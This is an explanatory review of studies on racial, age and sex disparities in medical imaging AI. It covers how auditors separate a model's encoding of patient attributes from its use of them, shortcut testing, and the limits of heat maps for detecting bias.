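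Lotfinia and colleagues tested how common this pattern is. They trained a simple classifier for each of 13 findings on top of each of nine public image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers), which gave 117 chest X-ray models. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of positive cases in the validation data. Positive here means that the finding is present, the reverse of the 2021 study, so a false positive is a false alarm rather than a missed disease.

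For each model, the researchers measured the gap between the race groups with the highest and lowest values. Chance alone produces some gap in a finite sample, so they resampled the patients 1,000 times to estimate how large that gap would be.

| Hospital data and measure | Median race gap | Median gap expected by chance | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, AUROC | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 of 117 |
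| MIMIC-CXR, false positive rate | 0.118 | 0.038 | 107 of 117 |
| CheXpert, AUROC | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 of 117 |
| CheXpert, false positive rate | 0.059 | 0.029 | 54 of 117 |

Underdiagnosis corresponds to low sensitivity, which didn't differ significantly by race in any model at either hospital. The 107 models therefore had unequal false alarms, which are only indirect evidence of unequal missed disease, because groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed disease. In MIMIC-CXR, the race group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, when about 29 would be expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the median model raised false alarms for 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays without the finding and 28% of white patients'. It detected the finding in 50% of Hispanic patients' X-rays that had it and 70% of white patients'.

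X-ray view and patient age did not fully explain the gaps in false alarms. The race gap, averaged over the two hospitals, was significant in 114 models. It remained significant in 102 when the team compared X-rays with the same view, and in 88 when they also matched patients by age band. Some of this decline may be due to the smaller groups.

Changing the encoder made little difference to the median gap in false positive rate, which was 0.092 for the public encoders, 0.096 for encoders trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each race category and 0.093 for a network with random, untrained weights. An untrained network can't have learned a bias, so the gap in that case must come from the images, the labels or the classifier on top. All the classifiers learned from the same kind of labels, so this experiment doesn't rule out label bias.

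Within hospitals, however, AUROC differed significantly between age bands in 64 models, so changing the threshold alone wouldn't make those models equally good for young and old patients. AUROC gaps between insurance groups were no longer significant once the team compared patients of similar age. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of X-rays from Medicare patients, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance.

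### Equal ranking or too few patients

The models may have ranked patients less accurately in some racial groups, even though no race gap in AUROC was significant. In MIMIC-CXR, a typical model needed a gap of about 0.082 to reach significance, even before the correction for testing many models. The median gap was 0.060, above the 0.046 expected by chance, so there may be a real difference smaller than that threshold. In CheXpert, the observed gap was almost exactly what chance would produce, which is better evidence of equality, though a typical model there still needed a gap of 0.065 to reach significance. The 117 models also share the same patients, so their results aren't independent.

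The team tested the method's power by assigning race at random and then adding noise to the scores of the smallest group. The test detected the resulting gap in 64% of cases when the median AUROC gap was 0.078, but in only 25% when it was 0.042. The sensitivity results are another reason for caution. If lower scores cause fewer false alarms in a group, they should also cause more missed disease, yet no sensitivity gap within a hospital was significant. This is probably because most findings are absent from most X-rays, which leaves far fewer images for measuring sensitivity than for measuring false alarms. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that future studies set a tolerable AUROC gap in advance and test for equivalence, as Watson and colleagues proposed for fairness audits in general.

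When the team combined the hospitals' data, the AUROC gap between race groups was significant in 40 models. This may reflect a difference between hospitals, because all the Hispanic test patients came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian ones from CheXpert. The combined data also has more patients, which makes real gaps easier to detect. Auditors can find gaps that don't exist if they treat several X-rays of one patient as independent. With race assigned at random, this error made 52% of the tests for false positive rates significant, compared with 5% when the team resampled whole patients.

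A test with this much power could also miss label bias. Suppose that in the invented example disease is equally common in both groups, but doctors record a random fifth of group B's sick patients as healthy. The network learns risks that are a fifth too low in group B: 69% for suspicious X-rays, 40% for doubtful ones and 11% for clear ones. At the 45% threshold, it again misses 40% of group B's sick patients. Measured against the faulty labels, the AUROC in group B is 0.77, only about 0.05 lower than in group A. An auditor with data like MIMIC-CXR would probably find no significant difference in AUROC and blame the threshold.

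Lotfinia and colleagues advise developers to examine each group's threshold before retraining a model, though they didn't test this correction. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned in 2021 against setting thresholds by group, partly because small groups have too little data to set them accurately. A hospital that set one for every combination of four race groups, two sexes, four age bands and three types of insurance would need 96 thresholds. Even a well-chosen threshold works only if the model ranks patients correctly. In the example with faulty labels, lowering group B's threshold to 40% would solve the problem because the doctors missed patients at random. If they had missed every sick patient with a doubtful X-ray, the network would rank doubtful X-rays below clear ones, and no threshold could correct that.

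## Race recognised from X-rays: telling stored information from used information

One explanation for the missed disease in the chest X-ray studies was that the networks recognized a patient's race or age and adjusted their disease scores. In 2022, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks can recognize race. This does not establish that disease models use that ability, which is harder to test.

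### How well networks recognize race

The team trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or white) using chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and Emory University. AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including in tests on X-rays from hospitals not represented in a network's training data. Networks that distinguished Black from white patients had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

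Radiologists don't normally see race in an X-ray. Yang and colleagues asked three radiologists to judge patients' race, sex and age from 480 chest X-rays, and found that the internal features of CheXzero, a neural network, contained more of this information than the radiologists could see.

The networks may have detected something that differs on average between racial groups, such as body weight. Gichoya's team tested this by predicting race from such information alone.

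| Information given to the model | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

None of these predicts race nearly as well as the images do. Networks also recognized race in patients with no recorded disease, and they still did so after the team clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays to remove information about bone density. The team accepts that several weak cues together could explain part of the result. They also assume that MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert patients had their X-rays taken in the same way whatever their race, but Lotter later found, in work on X-ray views, that acquisition settings contribute to race recognition.

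### Looking for the cue

Heat maps didn't help much in identifying the cue the network used to recognise race. When the team covered the regions that the maps highlighted, AUROC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. They also divided the X-rays into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was enough to recognise race almost as well as from the whole image. A heat map can correctly show which regions a network used and still be a poor guide to the cue, because the same information is available elsewhere in the image.

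Filtering gave a similar result. A low-pass filter blurs an image, leaving the broad shapes, while a high-pass filter leaves only edges and fine texture. Networks trained on either kind of image could still recognise race, even when the high-pass filtering was so strong that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell the pictures were X-rays. When X-rays were shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, networks still did slightly better than chance. These experiments show that the cue is spread across the image and across levels of detail, but nobody on the team could say what it was.

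Heat maps were more useful for heart scans. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) studied magnetic resonance images from 218 Black and 218 white volunteers, matched by age and sex. A network recognised race with 96% accuracy. Its Grad-CAM heat maps were brightest over the heart in only 6% of test images. In 42% they were brightest over other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, and in 50% over scanning artefacts.

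The team then checked this by changing the images. Cropping tightly around the heart cut accuracy to 55%, close to guessing, while blurring the heart alone reduced it only to 91%. The test set had just 84 people, but the difference is large. The practical benefit was smaller, because networks trained on the cropped images to outline the heart still worked less well for one race than the other, though the gap shrank.

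### Encoding without use

The 2022 paper on race recognition didn't test whether any disease model uses the ability to recognize race. Its claim that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes therefore goes further than its experiments. The paper inferred this because networks can recognize race and other studies had found racial disparities.

A hypothetical example shows the gap in this inference. Suppose a disease network turns each X-ray into two numbers, which its last layer combines into a disease score.

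| Patient | First number | Second number | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, group A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Sick, group B | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Healthy, group A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Healthy, group B | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

If the last layer adds the two numbers, sick patients score 4 and healthy patients score 0 in both groups, so the network doesn't use the group to compute the score. But the network still encodes the group, and an auditor who trains a new last layer to subtract the second number from the first will recover it perfectly.

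Now suppose the last layer counts the first number twice. Sick patients score 7 in group A and 5 in group B, so a threshold of 6 misses every sick patient in group B. This network uses the group, but the auditor's test gives the same result as before because the two numbers haven't changed.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* and ran the auditor's test on real networks. They froze each network, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict race from CheXpert images.

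| What the network had learned before the test | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Chest disease, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The numbers are AUROCs for telling each racial group from the other two. The network trained on everyday photographs had no X-rays in its training data, so it can't have learned to use race in diagnosis, but it scored as high as the disease networks. So a high score on this test is no evidence that a network uses race, though a score no better than chance would be some evidence that it doesn't.

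The team then looked for other evidence that the network used race. They trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together, reasoning that knowing race should help if it is relevant to predicting disease. Disease AUROC hardly changed. They also plotted the main directions in which the features varied between patients. In the disease-only network, they saw no obvious pattern for race or sex, although younger patients clustered with the healthy ones.

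This is fairly weak evidence that the networks ignored race. Small effects can be hard to see in plots, and statistical tests did find that the network's output for pleural effusion was distributed differently for Black patients. Even after the team resampled the CheXpert test set to balance age and disease rates, sensitivity for effusion was 0.72 for Black patients, 0.78 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. AUROC was also slightly lower for Black patients. The team found no strong evidence that race recognition caused these differences, but couldn't identify the cause.

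Later that year, Glocker, Jones and colleagues examined a foundation model, a large general-purpose network to which developers add a small classifier for each task (*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, 2023). Its features differed more between races and sexes than those of an ordinary network trained to detect disease.

### Cropping and masking the lungs

If the cue for race is everywhere in the image, removing the parts a diagnosis doesn't need might reduce it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained networks to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR images prepared in different ways and tested them on 51,627 X-rays from CheXpert. To measure how strongly the networks encoded race, they trained a new last layer to predict it, as in the 2023 study, but for four groups, including Hispanic patients.

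| Preparation | AUROC for race | AUROC for disease | Average racial gap in disease AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropping to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masking everything beyond the lungs and a margin | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Enhancing local contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Cropping slightly reduced race encoding and barely lowered diagnostic accuracy, and Sutariya and Petersen recommend it to reduce racial shortcut learning. But on the MIMIC-CXR test images, cropping didn't reduce race encoding (0.641, compared with 0.639 without it), and the racial gap there was slightly larger.

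The gaps also didn't change in step with how much information about race the networks stored. Masking removed the most information but didn't change the gap, which shrank under contrast enhancement even though the stored information stayed the same. The paper gives no uncertainty for the gaps, so these differences may be noise. Either way, the study measured how much information about race the networks stored, and its results don't establish that any of them used race as a shortcut.

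### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, proposed a more direct test. If a model's unfairness comes from using an attribute such as age, then making the model encode age more or less strongly should make it more or less unfair. The test works like this:

1. The auditor gives the disease network a second output that predicts age. Both outputs work from the same internal features.
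2. During training, the auditor multiplies the learning signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushes the network to encode age, and a negative one pushes it to discard information about age.
3. The auditor trains many such networks. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors with five training runs each, which gave 125 models per experiment.
4. For each model, the auditor freezes the features, trains a new layer to predict age from them, and records the average error in years.
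5. The auditor measures how much each model's error rates vary with age, and checks whether the models that encode age more strongly are also more unfair.

For step 5, the team fitted two curves (logistic regressions), one for how the chance of a flag changes with age among sick patients and one for healthy patients. The unfairness score is the average size of the two slopes:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\beta_{\text{sick}}| + |\beta_{\text{healthy}}|\right)$$

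A score of 0 means neither error rate rises or falls steadily with age. A score of 0.01 means the odds of a flag change by about 10.5% per decade of age, since $e^{0.01 \times 10} = 1.105$.

The main experiment used pleural effusion in the NIH X-rays, where patients with effusion were 3.1 years older on average than those without. The team also made a biased version of the training data, with an age gap of 11.2 years, and a balanced version with almost no gap. The table also includes an experiment on race and one on a skin-disease classifier. A positive correlation means that stronger encoding was associated with more unfairness.

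| Disease and attribute | Training data | Correlation | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | Original | 0.22 | Yes |
| Effusion, age | Biased | 0.67 | Yes |
| Effusion, age | Balanced | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart, race | CheXpert, Black and white patients | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne, age | Skin images | 0.18 | No |

(The paper gives the age correlations with the opposite sign, because it measures encoding by the error in predicted age.)

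The effusion results are what one would expect if the test works. The shortcut grew stronger when the team strengthened the link between age and disease, and disappeared when they removed it. The results also show that encoding alone is weak evidence that a model relies on age. Among models that encoded age about equally well, predicting it to within about nine years, those trained on balanced data had an average unfairness score of 0.0016 (a change of about 2% per decade), while those trained on biased data had 0.0384 (about 47% per decade).

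The experiment on race is the best evidence so far that a chest X-ray model can use race as a shortcut. Models were less fair the more they encoded race, and some of those that encoded it less were fairer than the original and no less accurate. The test covered only one disease at one hospital, so it doesn't show that every chest X-ray model uses race this way.

The acne classifier encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older people. Acne patients were 18.6 years younger than the others on average. However, making the model encode age more or less strongly had no consistent effect on the unfairness, which suggests that it has another cause. Acne may look different in older patients, the data may include too few of them, or their labels may be less accurate. If so, removing age information would be the wrong remedy.

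But it is hard to establish that unfairness doesn't change with the encoding. The acne correlation (0.18, *p* = 0.07) was only a little weaker than the effusion correlation that the team counted as a shortcut (0.22, *p* = 0.02). The test can miss a shortcut if the training doesn't change the encoding enough, or if some groups are too small to measure unfairness accurately. It also doesn't measure how much of the unfairness a shortcut causes. An outside auditor must be able to retrain the model many times, which a manufacturer may not allow.

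### Subgroup separability

Jones and Glocker call the ease of reading group membership from an input its subgroup separability, which is close to what G-AUDIT calls detectability. They explain its effect with the law of total probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* is the recorded diagnosis and *a* is the group. The first term on the right is the chance of a recorded diagnosis given this image and group *a*, and the second is the chance that the image belongs to someone in that group.

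Suppose that for X-rays with a certain shadow, doctors recorded disease in 60% of patients in group A and 40% in group B, and that half of these X-rays come from each group. If the image reveals the group with certainty, one *p*(*a* | *x*) term is 1 and the other is 0, so the model can learn a separate rule for each group and predict 60% for A and 40% for B. If the image reveals nothing about the group, both terms are 0.5, and the model has to predict 50% for everyone. If it reveals the group with 90% confidence, the predictions are 58% and 42%.

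Whether a model's ability to separate patient groups is harmful depends on why their recorded disease rates differ. If doctors missed disease in group B, a model that can separate the groups will reproduce their mistake, while one that can't will partly correct it by learning from group A. This explains why, in Jones and Glocker's mislabelling experiment, accuracy dropped significantly only where the groups could be separated with an AUROC above 0.9. If the rates truly differ, a model that predicts the same rate for everyone is less accurate for both groups.

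To measure how separable the groups were, researchers trained networks to predict the group directly, for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. Sex was both the hardest attribute to recognize, in retinal photographs (AUROC 0.642), and the easiest, in MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays (0.986). Race was easy to recognize in both chest X-ray datasets (0.936 and 0.951). In skin images, AUROC was 0.723 for sex, 0.803 for age and 0.891 for skin type.

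Separability also matters when choosing a remedy. Jones and Glocker compared ordinary training with methods that strip group information from a network's features, testing both on data without the planted bias. Stripping helped the disadvantaged group when separability was high, but made predictions substantially worse for both groups when it was low. They also proved that if the test data have the same distribution as the training data, removing information that an ordinary model would have encoded always loses some information useful for predicting the recorded label. Stripping makes sense only if the training data contain a bias that will be absent when the model is used, or that the model shouldn't reproduce.

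### Moving a fair model to another hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether removing group information works. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, attribute, training method and settings. Some methods gave more weight to under-represented groups, and others removed group information from the features.

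Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models predicting "no finding", 0.71 for race in models predicting effusion and 0.59 for sex in models predicting a collapsed lung. This fits the results of shortcut testing, though training settings that increase encoding could also widen the gaps in other ways.

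Within the same hospital, the corrections worked. The rate at which ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. The best methods closed that gap while keeping AUROC about the same. However, for the "no finding" label, models with more equal error rates had less equal calibration.

Models that were accurate on MIMIC-CXR were generally accurate at other hospitals too, but the gains in fairness didn't reliably carry over. In five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair on outside data, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak. But for effusion and age, fairness carried over almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98.

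For example, one model trained at Stanford predicted "no finding" equally well for women and men there. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital, it misclassified sick women as healthy 3.9 percentage points more often than at Stanford, but sick men only 0.8 points more often, which created a gap of 3.2 points.

A hospital may have to choose a model using only its own data. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, disease and attribute, the model that encoded the attribute least had smaller fairness gaps on the outside data, on average, than the model with the smallest gap on the original data. Reducing encoding may therefore be worthwhile, though it doesn't guarantee smaller gaps. There is less evidence for race than for age or sex because only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so the team could test whether racial fairness transferred at just one outside hospital.

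### Removing an attribute from finished features

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether disease classifiers use the patient information stored in a model's features. They took the features that six foundation models produced for 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images. For each patient attribute, they subtracted the part of the features that a linear model could predict from that attribute, retrained only the small disease classifier, not the whole network, and measured the loss of AUROC.

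| Attribute | AUROC for recognizing it | Loss of disease AUROC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to recognize but mattered most, which makes sense because it causes some of the findings the classifiers had to detect. Removing race reduced the average gap in AUROC between racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to measure encoding, use and disparities separately.

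The result gives only limited reassurance about race. The method removes only linear information, and a small neural network could still recognize race from the remaining features with an AUROC of 0.91. AUROC is also a poor measure of this kind of use. In the invented example with two numbers, the last layer that counted the first number twice ranked every sick patient above every healthy one, so its AUROC was already perfect. Removing the group information would not lower the AUROC, but it would stop the model from missing all the sick patients in group B. Since racial gaps in chest X-ray models are mostly differences in error rates at a shared threshold, an auditor should repeat the removal test with error rates.

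Removing an attribute can reduce accuracy even when the classifier isn't using it as a shortcut. Glaucoma and aging both change the optic disc, so removing the visual signs of age may also remove signs of glaucoma. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) separates the two explanations by pairing each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that age and sex no longer predict the disease within the pairs. If removing age or sex still reduces accuracy, that attribute must share visual signs with the disease. If accuracy no longer drops, the classifier was relying on the link between the attribute and the diagnosis.

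Sharma tested six foundation models on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Removing age and sex information lowered AUROC by 0.008 to 0.090, but in the matched pairs no drop was larger than 0.005, the smallest the test could detect. For an enlarged heart, matching by age alone left a small drop that disappeared after matching by sex as well, so an auditor who matched only by age would have mistaken a shortcut based on sex for a biological signal. The largest drop came from a glaucoma dataset with 79 matched pairs, too few to match by sex.

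The study didn't examine race. Relying on age isn't always wrong, because older people do get glaucoma more often, but a model that does so may flag healthy people because they are older. On the small glaucoma dataset, training one model further on the task left its AUROC unchanged but nearly doubled the correlation between its glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes.

Encoding is also an unreliable guide to privacy risks. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) tested three foundation models on CheXpert. A simple classifier could recognize race from the models' features with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.78. Within each model, patients whose age, race or sex was easier to read from the features were no more vulnerable to privacy leakage than other patients. The model that encoded these attributes most strongly leaked the most overall, but comparing three models can't show whether the encoding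 caused the leakage.

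## Heat maps tested against known bias and unequal performance

In the race-recognition experiments, nobody knew what the networks were detecting, so nobody could tell whether the heat maps highlighted the right thing. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing heat maps on networks with a known bias, usually one they introduced themselves.

### Randomizing the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes an early test of heat maps that didn't need a planted bias. The researchers reasoned that a heat map can't explain what a network has learned if the map stays the same after that learning is erased. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network to memorize them, and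 compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

The simple gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that drops negative signals as they pass back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without training. An auditor might take a crisp outline of the lungs as a sign that a network uses the lungs, even though an untrained network would produce almost the same picture.

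The result also depends on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed this modified test. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network, and such a map can still fail to reveal a bias.

### Planted cues

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested heat maps against known bias using hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a cue to the training images of a single class, such as children before puberty. The cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background.

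The positive controls were networks that switched more than 85% of other images to that class when the team added the cue. The negative controls switched fewer than 10%. The team then measured how similar the heat maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
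|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased network on a tagged X-ray, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unbiased network on a tagged X-ray, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Biased and unbiased networks on an X-ray without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the real one.)

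The maps exposed the tag when the auditor knew to look for it (top row). But the maps of the unbiased network also highlighted the tag, although that network ignored it. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the unbiased network matched the ideal map better (0.76) than those of the biased network (0.71). An auditor who saw a bright tag would therefore have little reason to conclude that the network used it. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even when the auditor knew about it.

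An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one. The paper concludes that the maps would give no warning in that case. The bottom row supports this clearly only for Guided Backprop, whose maps were much the same for both networks. The other methods' maps did differ, since the paper describes scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. Still, an auditor normally has only one network and no unbiased version to compare it with, and the map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations of biased and unbiased networks and argues more optimistically that some methods may detect unknown cues.

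The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating of the biased classifier was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible cues. So the maps made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores, which measure the classifier's reliance on a named concept.

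Even when maps do point to a bias, they may be a poor measure of its size. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, trained networks to tell photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses, with different proportions of men and women in each class. They examined 200 Grad-CAM maps per network and counted those that highlighted the face, hair or headwear instead of clothing or equipment. With balanced training data, the accuracy gap was 2 percentage points and 16% of the maps seemed to show bias. When all the doctors were men and all the nurses were women, the gap grew to 19 points, but the share of such maps rose only to 19%.

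### Synthetic bias in brain scans

Many differences between patients are harder to see than a tag, even once someone points them out. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, created brain scans with subtle differences in known places. Their tool, SimBA, deforms a template of an average brain. It deforms the whole brain to make each simulated person unique, then adds a local deformation in the left insular cortex to represent disease and another elsewhere to mark membership in a hypothetical group. The deformations are based on the variation among 50 real scans. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that an expert has to choose the regions.

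The dataset had 2,002 scans, about half of them with the disease. The group deformation was present in 70% of the diseased scans and 30% of the healthy ones, so a network could use it as a shortcut. The team made three versions of every simulated person: one without the group deformation, one with it next to the diseased region, and one with it in the opposite hemisphere.

The networks learned the shortcut. Compared with the version without the deformation, the gap in sensitivity between groups grew by 22 percentage points when the deformation was near the disease and 17 points when it was far away. The gap in false positive rates grew by 20 and 12 points, respectively. SmoothGrad maps highlighted both the diseased region and the group deformation, whether the deformation was near the disease or far away.

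The maps also reflected how well attempts to correct the bias worked. When the team reweighted the training data so that disease was no longer correlated with group membership, almost all of the added gap disappeared and the deformation faded from the maps. The team also tried training the network to discard group information. The group could then be predicted from the network's features no better than chance, but an added sensitivity gap of 12 points remained when the deformation was near the disease. The maps still highlighted the deformation, so in this case they were a better guide to the remaining bias than testing whether the features encoded the group.

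The third correction was to train a separate network for each group. This created a 23-point sensitivity gap even in scans without the group deformation, because one group's network was trained mostly on diseased brains and the other's mostly on healthy ones. A heat map can't locate this kind of disparity because no region of the brain causes it.

The conditions in these experiments favored the maps. The bias was confined to one place in well-aligned brain images, and the team averaged the maps over 10 correctly classified scans per group. The team also knew which region to check and had maps from an unbiased version of the same dataset, neither of which a hospital has.

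### Average maps by ethnicity in retinal screening

Even when no bias is known, an auditor can check whether a model's heat maps differ between groups. In *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) did this for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. They took 90,595 retinal photographs from EyePACS, a US screening program, and used those from 70% of the patients to train a ResNet-50 network to distinguish healthy eyes from eyes with any stage of the disease.

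They scaled each heat map so that its values added up to 1, averaged the maps within each ethnic group, and compared the averages with a measure they call the Explanation Consistency Score:

$$\text{ECS}(A,B) = 1 - JS(\mu_A \,\|\, \mu_B)$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the average map of group *A*, and *JS* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can be written with the entropy *H* as

$$JS(\mu_A \,\|\, \mu_B) = H\!\left(\tfrac{\mu_A+\mu_B}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(H(\mu_A) + H(\mu_B)\bigr)$$

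The divergence is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that don't overlap. The score runs in the opposite direction, so 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives each group's average score against the other four groups, based on heat maps made with a method called Score-CAM. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is the share of diseased eyes past the mildest stage.

| Group | Sensitivity | AUROC | Similarity to other groups' average maps | Diseased eyes past the mildest stage |
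|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian origin | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 69% |
| Asian | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 51% |
| African descent | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 50% |
| Latin American | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 51% |
| White | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 54% |

Sensitivity differed by 23 percentage points between groups, while heat-map similarity ranged from 0.89 to 0.92. A second heat-map method gave similarity scores of 0.85 to 0.88. Djoumessi and Berens conclude that the network relies on broadly similar visual evidence in all five groups, and that equal performance and consistent explanations are separate properties of a model.

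Part of the sensitivity gap may arise because patients of Indian origin more often had advanced disease, which is easier to see. But the other four groups had nearly the same mix of stages, and their sensitivity still ranged from 0.54 to 0.68. The decision threshold can't explain the whole gap either, because AUROC also differed.

It is hard to say whether a similarity of 0.90 is high. Suppose group A's average map places 70% of its weight on the left half of the retina and 30% on the right, while group B's does the opposite. The combined map is evenly split and has an entropy of 1 bit, while each group's map has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The divergence is the difference, 0.12, and the score is one minus the divergence, or 0.88, even though the two maps favor opposite sides. Scoring two random halves of the same group would show how much of the difference between groups is due to chance.

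The study also compared only correctly classified images. This left out the 46% of diseased eyes that the network missed among white patients and the 23% it missed among patients of Indian origin. If the network reliably finds large hemorrhages in everyone but misses faint early damage more often in one group, the maps of the detected cases could be identical across groups. Djoumessi and Berens left out errors so that different kinds of failure wouldn't blur the comparison. They list this as a limitation, but the missed cases matter most for a fairness audit.

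Averaging can also hide differences between groups in what the network relies on. Single maps had a similarity of only 0.53 to 0.57 to their own group's average, far below the similarity between the averages of different groups. Djoumessi and Berens find it reassuring that this figure was about the same in every group. But suppose that damage appears in a different place in each eye, and that the network relies on the damage in group A and on a random healthy spot in group B. Individual maps would vary equally in both groups, and both average maps would be evenly spread. The similarity between the two averages would be close to 1 even though the network relies on the right area in only one group.

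The team repeated the comparison within stages of the disease. For the mildest stage, similarity was 0.85 to 0.87 in four groups and 0.79 among Asian patients. Some of that difference may be noise, because the dataset had only 321 such images from Asian patients, with about 48 of them in the test set. Each map also had only 16 × 16 cells, so one cell covered 32 × 32 pixels of the photograph, which is large compared with the lesions of early retinopathy.

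### Comparing region rankings across models

Comparing heat maps from different models gives better evidence of a shortcut than comparing maps from different patients. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this method called OSCAR. To check whether a disease model uses sex as a shortcut, the auditor compares its maps with those of a model trained to predict sex and a reference model trained to predict the disease from data in which sex and disease are unrelated.

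1. The auditor makes a heat map of every test image for each model.
2. The auditor divides the images into regions and ranks these by average attribution.
3. For each model, the auditor takes the median rank of every region across all images.
4. The auditor measures how closely the disease model's ranking matches the sex model's, after removing what both share with the reference model.

Step 4 uses a partial correlation:

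$$\rho_{DS\cdot R} = \frac{\rho_{DS} - \rho_{DR}\,\rho_{SR}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{DR}^2)(1-\rho_{SR}^2)}}$$

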